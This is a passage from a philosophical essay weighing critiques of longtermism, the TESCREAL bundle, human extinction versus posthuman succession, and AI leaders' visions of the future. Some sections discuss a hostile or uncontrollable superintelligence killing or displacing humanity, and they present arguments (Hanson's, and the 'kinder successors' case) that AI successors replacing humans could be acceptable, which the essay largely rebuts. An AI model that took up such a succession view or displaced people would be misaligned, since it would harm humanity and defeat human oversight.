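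They concede that an unpopular view may be correct. But they argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one minority's theory determine which risks the world should take. A transhumanist, for example, would see slowing down technology as a risk, while somebody else would see it as a precaution. They think Ord's plan for humanity to make itself safe first and reflect on its potential later hides this disagreement, because we cannot tell which events would destroy our potential without some idea of what it is. They accept that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but they expect much less agreement about other dangers.

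The minority also has influence. When Cremer and Kemp first wrote, most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, with a great deal of money from technology billionaires. Its ideas had reached the British government and a report by the UN Secretary-General. A later book version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), adds that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the danger.

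Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to take emergency powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it became one of the foundations of mass surveillance. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Under the techno-utopian approach, they think, humanity must either develop technologies so dangerous that it has to watch everyone, or stop and never reach the future that the approach demands. People who reject that demand can simply ban the most dangerous technologies. As evidence that bans can work, Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research.

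They propose that researchers study what could kill large numbers of people separately from which futures are worth having, and state their moral assumptions openly. They want the field to recruit people with different backgrounds and values, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on its policy recommendations and approve them first. They expect such groups to make better judgements than like-minded experts and to reject monstrous trades. It is very hard to imagine a citizens' assembly agreeing to kill a billion people for a slightly better chance of reaching other galaxies.

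Longtermists can reply that research does not coerce anyone. If a few specialists study a danger that most people neglect, everyone may benefit, even if the specialists have unusual reasons for caring about it. This seems right, so the consent objection applies mainly to those who impose a risk or a policy on others, such as a government that installs surveillance, and not to a philosopher who only recommends it.

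Future people cannot attend an assembly, and the living may vote to leave them with radioactive waste or a ruined climate. By this reasoning, ignoring longtermists would be less democratic. But nobody knows how future people would vote, and anyone who speaks for them can claim trillions of votes that nobody has cast. An assembly might do better to appoint several people to argue for different views of what future people need, and then let citizens decide.

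The claim that democracy prevents extreme measures is weaker. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act by huge majorities. Bostrom predicts that if terrorists destroyed a few cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and he may well be right. The argument that diverse groups judge better also relies on models in which everyone is trying to solve the same problem, so it offers no guidance when people want different things. Democracy's advantage is that voters can change their minds and remove a government, unless emergency powers have already taken away that choice.

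Cremer and Kemp also face the complaint that preventing catastrophe takes too much control. The weather treaty dealt with a weapon of doubtful value that few countries could use, but a worldwide ban on a profitable and militarily important technology would need inspectors, monitoring and some penalty for states that refused to comply. Yudkowsky's proposed air strikes were meant to enforce such a ban. Cremer and Kemp would answer that countries could agree on the rules in public, with citizens overseeing the inspectors. That would make a ban far more legitimate than a superpower's decree, but it would still coerce countries that had not agreed.

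### Crary on longtermism as an ideology

Crary thinks longtermism would do harm even if no longtermist ever hurt anybody, because it gives AI companies an excuse. She regards it as an ideology, meaning roughly a set of ideas that hides injustice and so helps it continue. In her Public Seminar lecture, she traces it to the transhumanists of the 1990s and says that AI fortunes later paid for the institutes that made it respectable. The companies could then say that their technology leads to utopia, which matters more than the harm they are doing now. As current harms, she lists biased systems, exploited workers and damage to democratic institutions, and she cites projections that the industry will use more water than Denmark by 2027 and almost as much energy as Japan by 2030.

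Crary also objects to adding up well-being at all. Total utilitarians must prefer trillions of barely tolerable lives to a smaller number of very good ones if the total is higher, an implication philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. She compares this reasoning to that of fascists who welcome mass death for a glorious future. She also says some longtermists think a cosmic civilisation could justify mass suffering in the near term, though she names nobody in the lecture who holds this view.

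Crary's deeper complaint is that people who count only well-being cannot see many injustices. Suppose two towns have the same average income and health, but in one of them the poorer families are descended from people whom the richer families drove off their land. Only someone who knows the history can see what is wrong. A utilitarian can answer that the injustice probably still makes people poorer, angrier or less secure, and that a careful count would include these effects. Crary would reply that one has to understand the injustice before knowing what to count.

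Her charge leaves out much of what longtermists believe. Many of them regard advanced AI as the greatest danger to humanity, and Bostrom's arithmetic favours caution over speed. In 2022, Elon Musk linked to *Astronomical Waste* and called it "likely the most important paper ever written", and the next year he founded an AI company, xAI. People can clearly use longtermism as an excuse while ignoring half of its claims. It is harder to show that AI companies would have behaved better without it, since mining and textile firms have polluted rivers and underpaid their workers without any theory about the far future.

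## The charge that the utopia excludes or replaces people, since 2023

Crary traced longtermism back to the transhumanists of the 1990s. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, trace it further back, to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Torres and Gebru made this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Many developers see AGI as the last step before superintelligence.

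### Seven ideologies under one name

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds far beyond present limits |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, hostile to every limit on human life |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence is coming, and will transform everything |
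| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better (the community that formed around Yudkowsky) |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

Cosmism here mainly means the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, not Fedorov's plan to raise the dead.

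The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that whenever their draft mentioned someone influential, they had to list every movement that person was associated with. Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expected a singularity and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with a leading effective altruist organisation.

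Jaiswal (2025) lists four things that the movements share in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper. They descend from transhumanism and have many of the same members. They expect AGI to bring either paradise or apocalypse. According to the paper, the prejudices of the old eugenicists also appear among them, including a preoccupation with IQ. They have great influence over the technology industry, partly through billionaires such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel.

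Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Eugenicists in the first wave, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to change the population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Those in the second hope to improve people within a single generation, using genetic engineering and other new technologies. Gebru and Torres say transhumanism combines second-wave methods with a goal some first-wave eugenicists already had, to create something better than humanity instead of merely the best humans.

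Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a definite job instead of AGI, and their reason does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a program that reads breast scans by giving it scans, but nobody can list all the tests that a machine for every purpose would have to pass. Gebru and Torres therefore regard AGI as unsafe by design. Companies also disagree on what AGI is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's definition, which refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

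### Descent, influence and blame

The paper makes a historical claim about where these ideas came from, a sociological claim about what drives the AI companies, and a moral claim about prejudice and harm. Someone could accept one and reject the others.

Establishing the history requires showing who took which ideas from whom. The evidence is good for transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The evidence is weaker for effective altruism, which draws more on Singer's arguments about famine. Gebru herself told Truthdig that people in the last few movements on the list need not be transhumanists.

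Bad origins don't discredit an idea, though. Galton also invented the statistical method of correlation, and a doctor who uses it to study a vaccine is not practising eugenics. The worst eugenicists had governments sterilise people against their will, whereas most transhumanists want individuals to decide for themselves. Torres calls this "liberal eugenics" and expects it to restrict freedom in practice. Even without any law, parents who disliked enhancement might feel they had to buy it for their children if employers hired only enhanced applicants.

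The sociological claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many people working on it do not hold them. Testing this would require knowing whether the race would have happened without the believers. Timing gives some evidence. Gebru recalls that about ten years earlier, people who wanted to save the world by working on superintelligence were on the fringe of AI research, and many in the field laughed at them. If believers funded this work before it looked profitable, profit cannot fully explain how it began. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres dates the movement's great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015.

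Profit can explain much more about why the race continues. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want to make money, but calls the ideologies an equally integral part of the picture. It is hard to see what evidence would show that the two are equal. Truthdig also reports that the investor Marc Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. He may have meant it as a joke at his critics' expense. An investor can also believe in a glorious future and still want a good return.

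The moral claim needs different evidence. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces the paper on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The page says that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its systems harm marginalised groups as a result. As evidence of prejudice, the paper quotes leading figures and points to their support for Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his writing on race and IQ. This shows that some prominent people hold such views or tolerate them. To show that the views are widespread, someone would have to survey the movement and compare it with, say, other engineers. It is harder still to show that these attitudes cause the harm, because software can discriminate whatever its developers believe. A bank's lending software, for example, can discriminate if it learns from the bank's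 past decisions.

A related complaint is that elites worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them too. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records this suspicion in its survey of the quarrel between researchers on present harms and researchers on future risks. Even if the suspicion is correct, it explains only why elites focus on extinction, and they could still be right about the danger.

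### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan begins by granting that the concept is useful, because outsiders need a name for what people like Yudkowsky and Andreessen share. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to the way American Republicans and Democrats both take voting for granted.

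But Brennan says that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres also describes the bundle as a secular religion. Brennan sees nothing sinister in that, replying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

Much of Torres's case that the bundle is dangerous rests on thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's view that we should let one person be tortured to spare an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan answers that moral philosophers routinely discuss repugnant cases, and that there is little evidence of longtermists acting on theirs. Many longtermists talk about getting off "the crazy train", meaning they follow an argument only so far. They treat the demand to kill people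 for a tiny reduction in risk as a paradox to solve, not as advice. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled account of where to get off, which is a serious admission because it leaves a good deal to each person's temperament.

Torres also objects to putting future people before present ones. Brennan points out that anyone who pays more for petrol to prevent flooding a century from now does this too. Large effective altruist funders support work for both groups, and things that help people now, such as peace and education, usually help later generations as well. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and others will worry more about the climate, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

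Brennan's own example suggests otherwise. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that this should make most people care somewhat more about the climate, but should make a longtermist consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Both groups use the same estimate, so the difference must come from the philosophy. A one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction means an expected loss of eight million of the people now alive. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, it also means an expected loss of a hundred billion future people.

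Brennan also argues that the people in the bundle behave like any other social movement: they raise money, advise governments and try not to offend anyone needlessly. On nuclear war, Brennan says that Yudkowsky reasons as statesmen have since 1945. Torres also wants to halt AI research but, Brennan says, does not explain how to enforce a halt without some threat of force.

Finally, Brennan objects to Torres's alternative. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and elsewhere for ending economic growth. Brennan replies that through most of history only half of all children reached the age of 15, whereas 96% do now, and that disabled people and premature babies would die without machines. Torres may have meant only that we should avoid the most dangerous inventions, but Brennan notes that Bostrom proposed that rule first.

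These replies mostly answer the charge that the bundle is dangerous. They have much less bearing on its descent from eugenics or on whether prejudice affects how its members imagine the future.

### Whether every utopia shuts someone out

Torres argues that every utopia excludes someone, because calling a society perfect implies that some people or ways of life would spoil it. Its builders must then keep them away, change them or get rid of them. For example, the traditional Christian heaven excludes unbelievers and a classless society excludes landlords.

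*Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, whom she calls Man, as if he were all of humanity. The paper says that the utopias of the TESCREAL bundle promise to liberate everyone but rely on this idea of Man, which leaves out Black and marginalised people. The exclusion need not be deliberate. If the designers of a posthuman mind took their own education and tastes as the standard of a good mind, they might regard what other people value as a defect to repair.

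Many disabled people have a similar worry. Some deaf people would welcome a world without deafness, but others use sign language, belong to a deaf community and do not think there is anything to cure. A utopian could offer treatment and let them refuse it, but if almost everyone accepted, the community might become too small to survive.

The argument applies to Torres as well. Torres hopes for a humbler society, closer to nature and with lower birth rates, and Brennan asks what would happen there to babies in intensive care. Torres could answer that hospitals would stay. But people who want many children, or who want to live on Mars, would still be less able to pursue those aims than they are now.

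Exclusion alone cannot be the objection, because any society that bans slavery frustrates people who would like to own slaves. Nozick's framework restricts only those who want to force others into one way of life, and they lose power over other people but still have a place to live. Fedorov's utopia would have included even the dead. Torres's argument is most convincing when the utopia has no place for people who threaten nobody, and the largest such group would be human beings as a whole.

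### Two meanings of human extinction

In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres separates two things that people may mean by human extinction. Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out. Final extinction happens if our species dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants behind. They come apart in some of the futures that cosmic utopians discuss:

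| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| A plague kills everyone, and nothing replaces us | Yes | Yes |
| People choose to have posthuman children until no humans are left | Yes | No |
| A hostile AI kills everyone and carries on | Yes | Only if the AI is not our descendant |
| Posthumans settle the stars while humans live on Earth | No | No |

Torres uses the distinction against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everybody on Earth and that governments must stop companies from building it. Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction and would accept the end of our species if the right posthumans took over, though readers will assume that they want the species to survive.

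The main evidence is Yudkowsky's interview remarks, as Torres quotes them. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not concerned about being replaced by a better organism but worried that "the organism won't be better". In another conversation, he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and enjoyed their existence. In a third, he wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have enhanced ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a "very crippled child".

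Torres also quotes Yudkowsky's qualifications. He said that the sacrifice was not a choice we actually face, and that he saw the case for letting a living person take eternal youth and refuse any brain upgrade. Torres emphasizes a remark about clearing all the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park, and treats it as a callous plan to eliminate us. But in the passage Torres quotes, the sentence starts with "Maybe" and refers to people's sentiment, apparently about the planet. Yudkowsky had just described happy beings living in a vast computer powered by the Sun, so he may have meant that people would move there and keep the Earth out of affection instead of taking it apart for materials.

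Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to stop now and build superintelligence later. Torres cites a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic" but that we should build them only once we know how to do so safely. This supports the complaint that a reader of the book could easily miss how much they hope for from superintelligence, but not Torres's statement that they want it as quickly as possible. The interview remarks are Yudkowsky's alone, so they are much weaker evidence about Soares.

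The remark about children is more troubling than the one about sacrifice, because the latter describes an imaginary dilemma. If every living person could refuse enhancement but nobody had human children any more, the species would stop renewing itself without anyone having to die. Yudkowsky's extrapolation procedure would give everyone now alive a say, and many of them would want human grandchildren. He can hold his own opinion about the best future and still accept the procedure's outcome, even if it differs.

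For now, Torres and the authors want nearly the same policy. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but does not believe anyone could control a self-improving machine, and so wants a permanent ban. Someone who trusts neither side's view of the far future could support a halt and leave the rest of the argument to later generations.

### The defence of AI successors

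Yudkowsky would accept successors if they were good enough, but others doubt that we should be choosy. In 2023 Hanson revived Moravec's idea of intelligent machines as our children, in an article that Ćirković quotes with approval in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). Hanson says future AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants" and not invading aliens. He argues that natural selection favours creatures who help their descendants, including very different ones, so an instinct to fight AIs because they are strange would be a great evolutionary mistake.

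This argument is weak if we take it literally. Natural selection favours helping those who carry our genes, and a computer program carries none. We also can't infer what we ought to do from what evolution favours, since it gave us a taste for sugar that ruins our teeth. Hanson's comparison is stronger as a point about culture. Parents have long watched their children abandon the religion or language they grew up with, and most have loved them anyway. AIs that learnt from human writing might preserve more of what we care about than our own descendants in ten thousand years would.

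Another defence does not appeal to evolution. If our successors were kinder, wiser and capable of far greater happiness than we are, preferring a world of humans just because they are human would seem to be the same kind of mistake as a racist's preference for a world of white people. This is a good reason to treat such beings decently if they exist, but a poor reason to give up our place to them, because a person's claim to stay alive does not depend on whether someone better could take their place. We would also need to know that the successors felt anything, because otherwise nobody would enjoy the civilisation they built, however grand it was.

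Humanists answer that human beings matter for their own sake, not as a stage on the way to something else. Torres says we should value our species as an end in itself. Adam Kirsch defends a similar humanism in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) and describes two attacks on it. Some environmentalists, whom he calls antihumanists, would welcome a world without people because they think it would be better for nature, while transhumanists look forward to minds that will surpass us. Kirsch thinks both lead to a world without us. He adds that if we knew our species would disappear in fifty years, the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd.

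Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, answers that Kirsch has misunderstood evolution, because new forms of life need not wipe out old ones. Bacteria carried on when cells with a nucleus appeared, and found new places to live inside and around them. Birds flourished alongside mammals. He says most actual transhumanists do not think the extinction of ordinary humans is necessary or desirable.

His examples refute the claim that replacement is inevitable by showing that old forms can survive, but they do not show that we would. Bacteria and mammals seldom compete for the same things, whereas humans and posthumans might both want the Earth. The other human species that once lived alongside ours, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. Ćirković dismisses the fear that advanced AI will exterminate us as unsupported nonsense, but examples such as birds cannot settle whether it will.

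He says that humanity would "disappear" only if it vanished without trace, not if it changed into posthumans who kept all our values and knowledge and added to them. So he defends transhumanists against the charge of wanting final extinction, but accepts terminal extinction if the change is for the better. Torres and Kirsch object to both kinds of extinction.

Ćirković also argues that Kirsch's humanism would not last. He says evolution will continue whatever we decide, and a society that stayed exactly as human as ours would need some way to deal with a fanatic with a terrible weapon. He asks whether it would have to ban AI research and the settlement of space, and thinks that people who treat humanity as fixed give future people no say. But a humanist doesn't have to stop all change, and can support curing diseases and policing weapons while opposing anything that would end the species.

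### Becker's doubts that it could happen

None of this matters much if the vision is physically impossible. Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the vision's believers have mistaken science fiction for a forecast. The book's second chapter, "Machines of Loving Grace", is mainly about Kurzweil, who expects to bring back his dead father by feeding letters, DNA and people's memories of him into an AI.

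Kurzweil's case rests on a chart in which the major events of evolution and technology come closer and closer together. Becker replies that any list of memorable events will look like this, because we remember the recent past in more detail. Someone who can name ten inventions from the last century, ten from the previous thousand years and ten from all the time before will seem to have found an acceleration, even if people invented things at a steady rate. The chart also leaves out events that would break the pattern, such as the invention of gunpowder and the germ theory of disease.

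Becker accepts that some trends were exponential, but says that all of them end. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, rising about two-million-fold. By Becker's figures, the smallest transistors are now around 0.3 nanometres across and a silicon atom is about 0.2, so transistors cannot halve in size again. Economists at Stanford and MIT also found that keeping chips improving at the same rate had come to take 18 times as much research effort.

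Diminishing returns count against Good's intelligence explosion, but less than Becker suggests. Research effort had to rise 18-fold, but computing power rose far more. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers could have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. They might still have had to wait for factories and experiments, and they would have faced the same limit from the size of atoms that human researchers face.

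Becker has two doubts about minds on computers. The first is that simulating a brain may take far more computing power than Kurzweil thought, perhaps ten million times his highest estimate of 10¹⁹ operations per second, according to a 2008 study that Bostrom helped to write. The second is that the brain may not be a computer at all, since it works through chemistry and a living body, and Becker therefore thinks that AGI is a long way off. That does not follow, because a machine may not have to work like a brain to be intelligent, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. AI systems have improved enormously since Becker wrote, without anyone copying a brain. His doubts are much more serious for the hope of recreating Kurzweil's father or of living for ever as software, because both require a copy of a particular person.

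Becker also notes that no human has travelled faster than the crew of Apollo 10, who reached just under 40,000 kilometres per hour in 1969. At that speed, a trip to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take about 115,000 years. The fastest probe reaches 0.064% of the speed of light, but only by falling towards the Sun. A ship that could maintain that speed would still need 6,600 years to reach the star.

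These figures reduce Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated minds alive at once. At the probe's speed, settlers could cross our own galaxy in about 160 million years, but crossing the Virgo Supercluster would take longer than stars like the Sun will last. That leaves roughly a hundredth of the stars. If a brain needs 10²⁶ operations per second instead of the 10¹⁷ that Bostrom assumed, each star could also support only a billionth as many minds. The total falls to

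10³⁸ × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁹ = 10²⁷,

which is still vastly more people than have ever lived. So Becker's physics does little harm to the longtermist argument, unless minds cannot run on computers or people cannot survive the journey at all. It does far more harm to the hope that anyone now alive will see the stars settled.

Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while also wanting heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. But trying to build something impossible can still cause damage. For example, a firm that tried to build a perpetual motion machine might cheat its investors and pollute a river.

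Ćirković has a better reply about Mars. Becker writes that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were coming, we would be safer on Earth than in the kind of Mars base that Musk wants, because everyone there would die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković says that any settlement will depend on Earth at first and later support itself, so the sooner it starts, the sooner it will be independent. Becker seems right about the first base, and Ćirković may be right about a much later one, although he does not estimate how long that would take.

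Becker thinks that most of our great problems are social and that "technology can't heal the world". Ćirković, following the novelist Ursula Le Guin, replies that "technology" should include every way in which people deal with the material world. They disagree mostly about the word, since a vaccine needs a health service to deliver it whether or not we call the health service technology. Ćirković also mocks Becker for saying he does not know what we should hope for in place of an immortal future in space, though Popper would have found that answer respectable.

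### Choice, succession and force

Suppose a woman of eighty gets an implant to repair her memory, likes the result, and goes on changing herself until nobody would call her human. If she understood the risks and could have stopped at any point, the replacement objection has little force, because she has replaced only herself. Torres's worry about pressure still applies. It gives us a reason to protect people who refuse such changes, but not to forbid others from choosing them.

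Gradual succession is harder to judge, because free choices can add up to an end that nobody chose. Imagine that in each generation nine-tenths of human couples have human children and the rest have posthuman ones. After 50 generations, the human population would have fallen from eight billion to about 41 million. After 200 generations, or some 5,000 years, it would be

8 × 10⁹ × 0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 people.

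Nobody has died early or lost a right, so anyone who objects must think humanity has value beyond the lives of its individual members. Many of us value languages this way, and feel a loss when the last speaker of one dies, even if her children were happy to speak another. It seems reasonable to feel the same about our species and to help people who want to keep it going. Forcing couples to have human children for its sake would be much harder to defend.

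Forced displacement is different, because it wrongs people who exist. If machines or posthumans killed us, sterilised us or took the land we need for food, we could condemn them without any theory about the value of the species. Their happiness would not excuse them, just as being richer and more cultivated would not entitle people to a poorer neighbour's house. Yudkowsky's imaginary sacrifice is a case of forced displacement, however wonderful the beings it would create.

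A real transition might fall between these cases. If machines did all the work and their owners held all the land, people might agree to become posthuman because they could not otherwise earn a living. Their agreement would show little unless they could easily have refused, as Bader argues about Nozick's communities. People who wanted to stay human would need rights to an income, to somewhere to live and to raise human children. Bernal's unaltered humans had a comfortable zoo, but only for as long as their keepers chose to maintain it. Nobody has yet explained how people could enforce such rights for thousands of years against beings far more capable than themselves.

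## What AI developers say they are building towards, and what the public wants, 2023 to 2026

Whether people could keep such rights depends partly on what AI developers hope for. Several developers have described their hopes, and not all of them are cosmic utopians.

### The builders' hopes

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He thinks everything good comes from growth, and that growth comes from markets and technology working together as a "techno-capital machine". He says that with enough energy and intelligence, the Earth could easily hold 50 billion people, and many more could live on other planets. He calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". But he also writes that "we are not Utopians", because he takes people as they are and expects improvement without perfection.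 This answers part of Popper's case, because nobody has to enforce a blueprint. It does little to answer the consent objection, because Andreessen's list of enemies includes the precautionary principle and "tech ethics", which are among the few means other people have of slowing him down.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more specific. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes AI systems working together like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks they could do in five to ten years the biology that would take human scientists fifty to a hundred. He hopes for an end to most cancer and nearly all infectious disease, lifespans of about 150 years, and very fast growth in poor countries. He deliberately leaves out uploaded minds and space exploration because he thinks talk of them stops people from taking the subject seriously. He also dislikes it when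 AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thinks it dangerous for companies to see themselves as shaping the world alone.

Popper might have approved of Amodei's list, since it consists mostly of evils that people suffer from now. Amodei's politics are more ambitious. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. If all goes well, he says, the result could be an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand. Many of us would much prefer that to a lasting dictatorship. But people outside the coalition would have had no say in it, and a permanent arrangement made in a hurry may need revising.

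Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the AI takeoff had started. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and imagines that we might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next, but he mentions space only in passing. He says people will still love their families and swim in lakes, while some may decide to connect their brains to machines. He wants researchers to make superintelligence safe first, and companies to then make it cheap and widely available. Users would do as they liked within broad limits decided by society. He doesn't explain how society would decide them, but hopes the conversation will start soon.

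Elon Musk has the largest ambitions. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, took over his AI company, xAI. The new mission, in his words, was to "make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and "extend the light of consciousness ..." (Fortune, 2026). Musk added that data centres in orbit would pay for bases on the Moon, a civilisation on Mars and eventually expansion through the universe. He says far more about spreading consciousness than about how the conscious beings would live, and their lives could be miserable.

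In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed giving superintelligence to everybody. His *The Future is for Everyone* calls for individual empowerment, invention and a balance of power. Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, reports his argument that no single system could reflect all of humanity's competing values, and that AI should help people pursue their own goals instead of enforcing "a centralized dogma".

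Zuckerberg's proposal is a direct answer to the plurality objection, and it resembles Nozick's framework. But Nozick thought his framework would need an authority strong enough to stop anyone who tried to conquer the rest. Zuckerberg instead relies on several AI systems to check one another, and on companies to devote most of their computing power to what people want. If one company broke that rule and its system became much more powerful than the others, they might be unable to stop it.

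Three months later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded less confident. He wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving, and that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed that the company's AI had helped him prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had yet checked the proof when Giella reported the episode in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* adds that Wang called it "lazy" to believe that superintelligence is inevitable, so the only remaining question is how to build it safely. He wants technology that gives all humans greater agency.

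In the same statement, Wang said he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, Meta's plan to give everyone superintelligence can empower people only if the systems stay well below that level, or if someone finds a way to control systems that capable.

| | End state | Scale | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
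| Andreessen | Endless growth, but no perfection | Earth, then other planets | Entrepreneurs and markets |
| Amodei | Victory over most disease and much poverty | Earth | At first, a coalition of democracies |
| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy | Mainly Earth | Users, within limits set by society |
| Musk | Consciousness spread as far as possible | The stars | In practice, the company he controls |
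| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence in everyone's hands | Earth | Individuals, with rival AIs as checks |
| Wang | People with greater agency | Earth | Humans |

Only Musk makes reaching the stars part of his company's mission, and only Andreessen comes close. The others want an enormously better life on Earth and say little about what happens after the first few decades. But this is weak evidence that they have no cosmic ambitions, because they wrote for investors, employees and regulators. Someone who hoped to fill the galaxy with digital minds would have good reason to focus on goals like curing cancer when writing for those readers.

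### Life in a solved world

If AI developers get what they want, machines will be able to do every job. Amodei admits that he finds work and meaning the hardest part of his subject. He answers that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. Someone can enjoy playing chess while knowing that thousands of people, and a program on their phone, would beat them.

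Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) shows why this may not be enough. He assumes that humanity has survived, governs itself well and has nearly the best technology possible, and asks what would be left for people to do. Losing one's job is the shallow part of the problem, because retired people and children manage without one. The deeper part is that we also do many things in our free time for the sake of a result. A pill could keep us fitter than exercise does, and a machine could put knowledge into our brains without study. Parents read to their children partly to help them learn, and a robot might read better. People could still play chess for fun, but someone who gardens for the vegetables would no longer have a reason to do it.

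Bostrom offers several replies. People could feel wonderful all the time. Their experience could also be rich if they devoted their time to beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, or take up artificial purposes, as a golfer does when he adopts the goal of getting a ball into a hole with a club, though carrying it there would be easier. Some purposes would also survive because they depend on other people or on tradition. For example, a woman who promised her grandmother that she would personally tend the grave could not keep that promise by having a robot do it.

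The last reply seems the strongest, because it does not require people to redesign their feelings, and much of what we now value in family life and religion has this form. But promises and traditions need communities that outlast the change, so the people who plan such a world would have to preserve them. A generation that machines had displaced from its old communities might have few left. Bostrom deliberately assumes that the political problems are solved, and describes life for people who have a secure share of the wealth without explaining how they got it.

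In her November 2026 essay *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper complained that futurists expect the economy to grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold, yet describe a world with "not all that much that most of us can look forward to" (quoted by Hanania). She thinks that if AI becomes as powerful as researchers believe it will, we should use it to build a world we would be eager to live in, rather than one to which we are unhappily resigned.

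Hanania, a political commentator, likes Piper's work but found the essay annoying. As he sums it up, AI goes well and brings wealth beyond our wildest imaginations, and she thinks "it might kind of suck". Anyone who shares his irritation can point to the size of the gain. If the world economy grew a hundredfold while the share going to the poorer half of humanity fell to a tenth of what it is now, that half would still be ten times as rich:

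100 × 0.1 = 10.

That is a great deal to look forward to for a family that cannot afford clean water or a doctor, and so is a cure for a child's leukaemia.

But Piper's complaint is that we could do much better, not that wealth is bad, and the people most likely to find it persuasive already have clean water and a doctor. A lawyer or an electrician in a rich country who turns to these forecasts reads that a machine will do her work, that she will receive an income from somewhere, and that the important discoveries will be made without her. She may reasonably ask what she would gain besides more things. Amodei would say longer life and better health, which is a good answer but an incomplete one. None of the developers describes an ordinary week in their future in enough detail for her to tell whether she would like it. Leaving out that detail may be wise, given how badly past writers have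 done, but it makes it harder to claim that people want such a future.

### Belief, profit and rivalry
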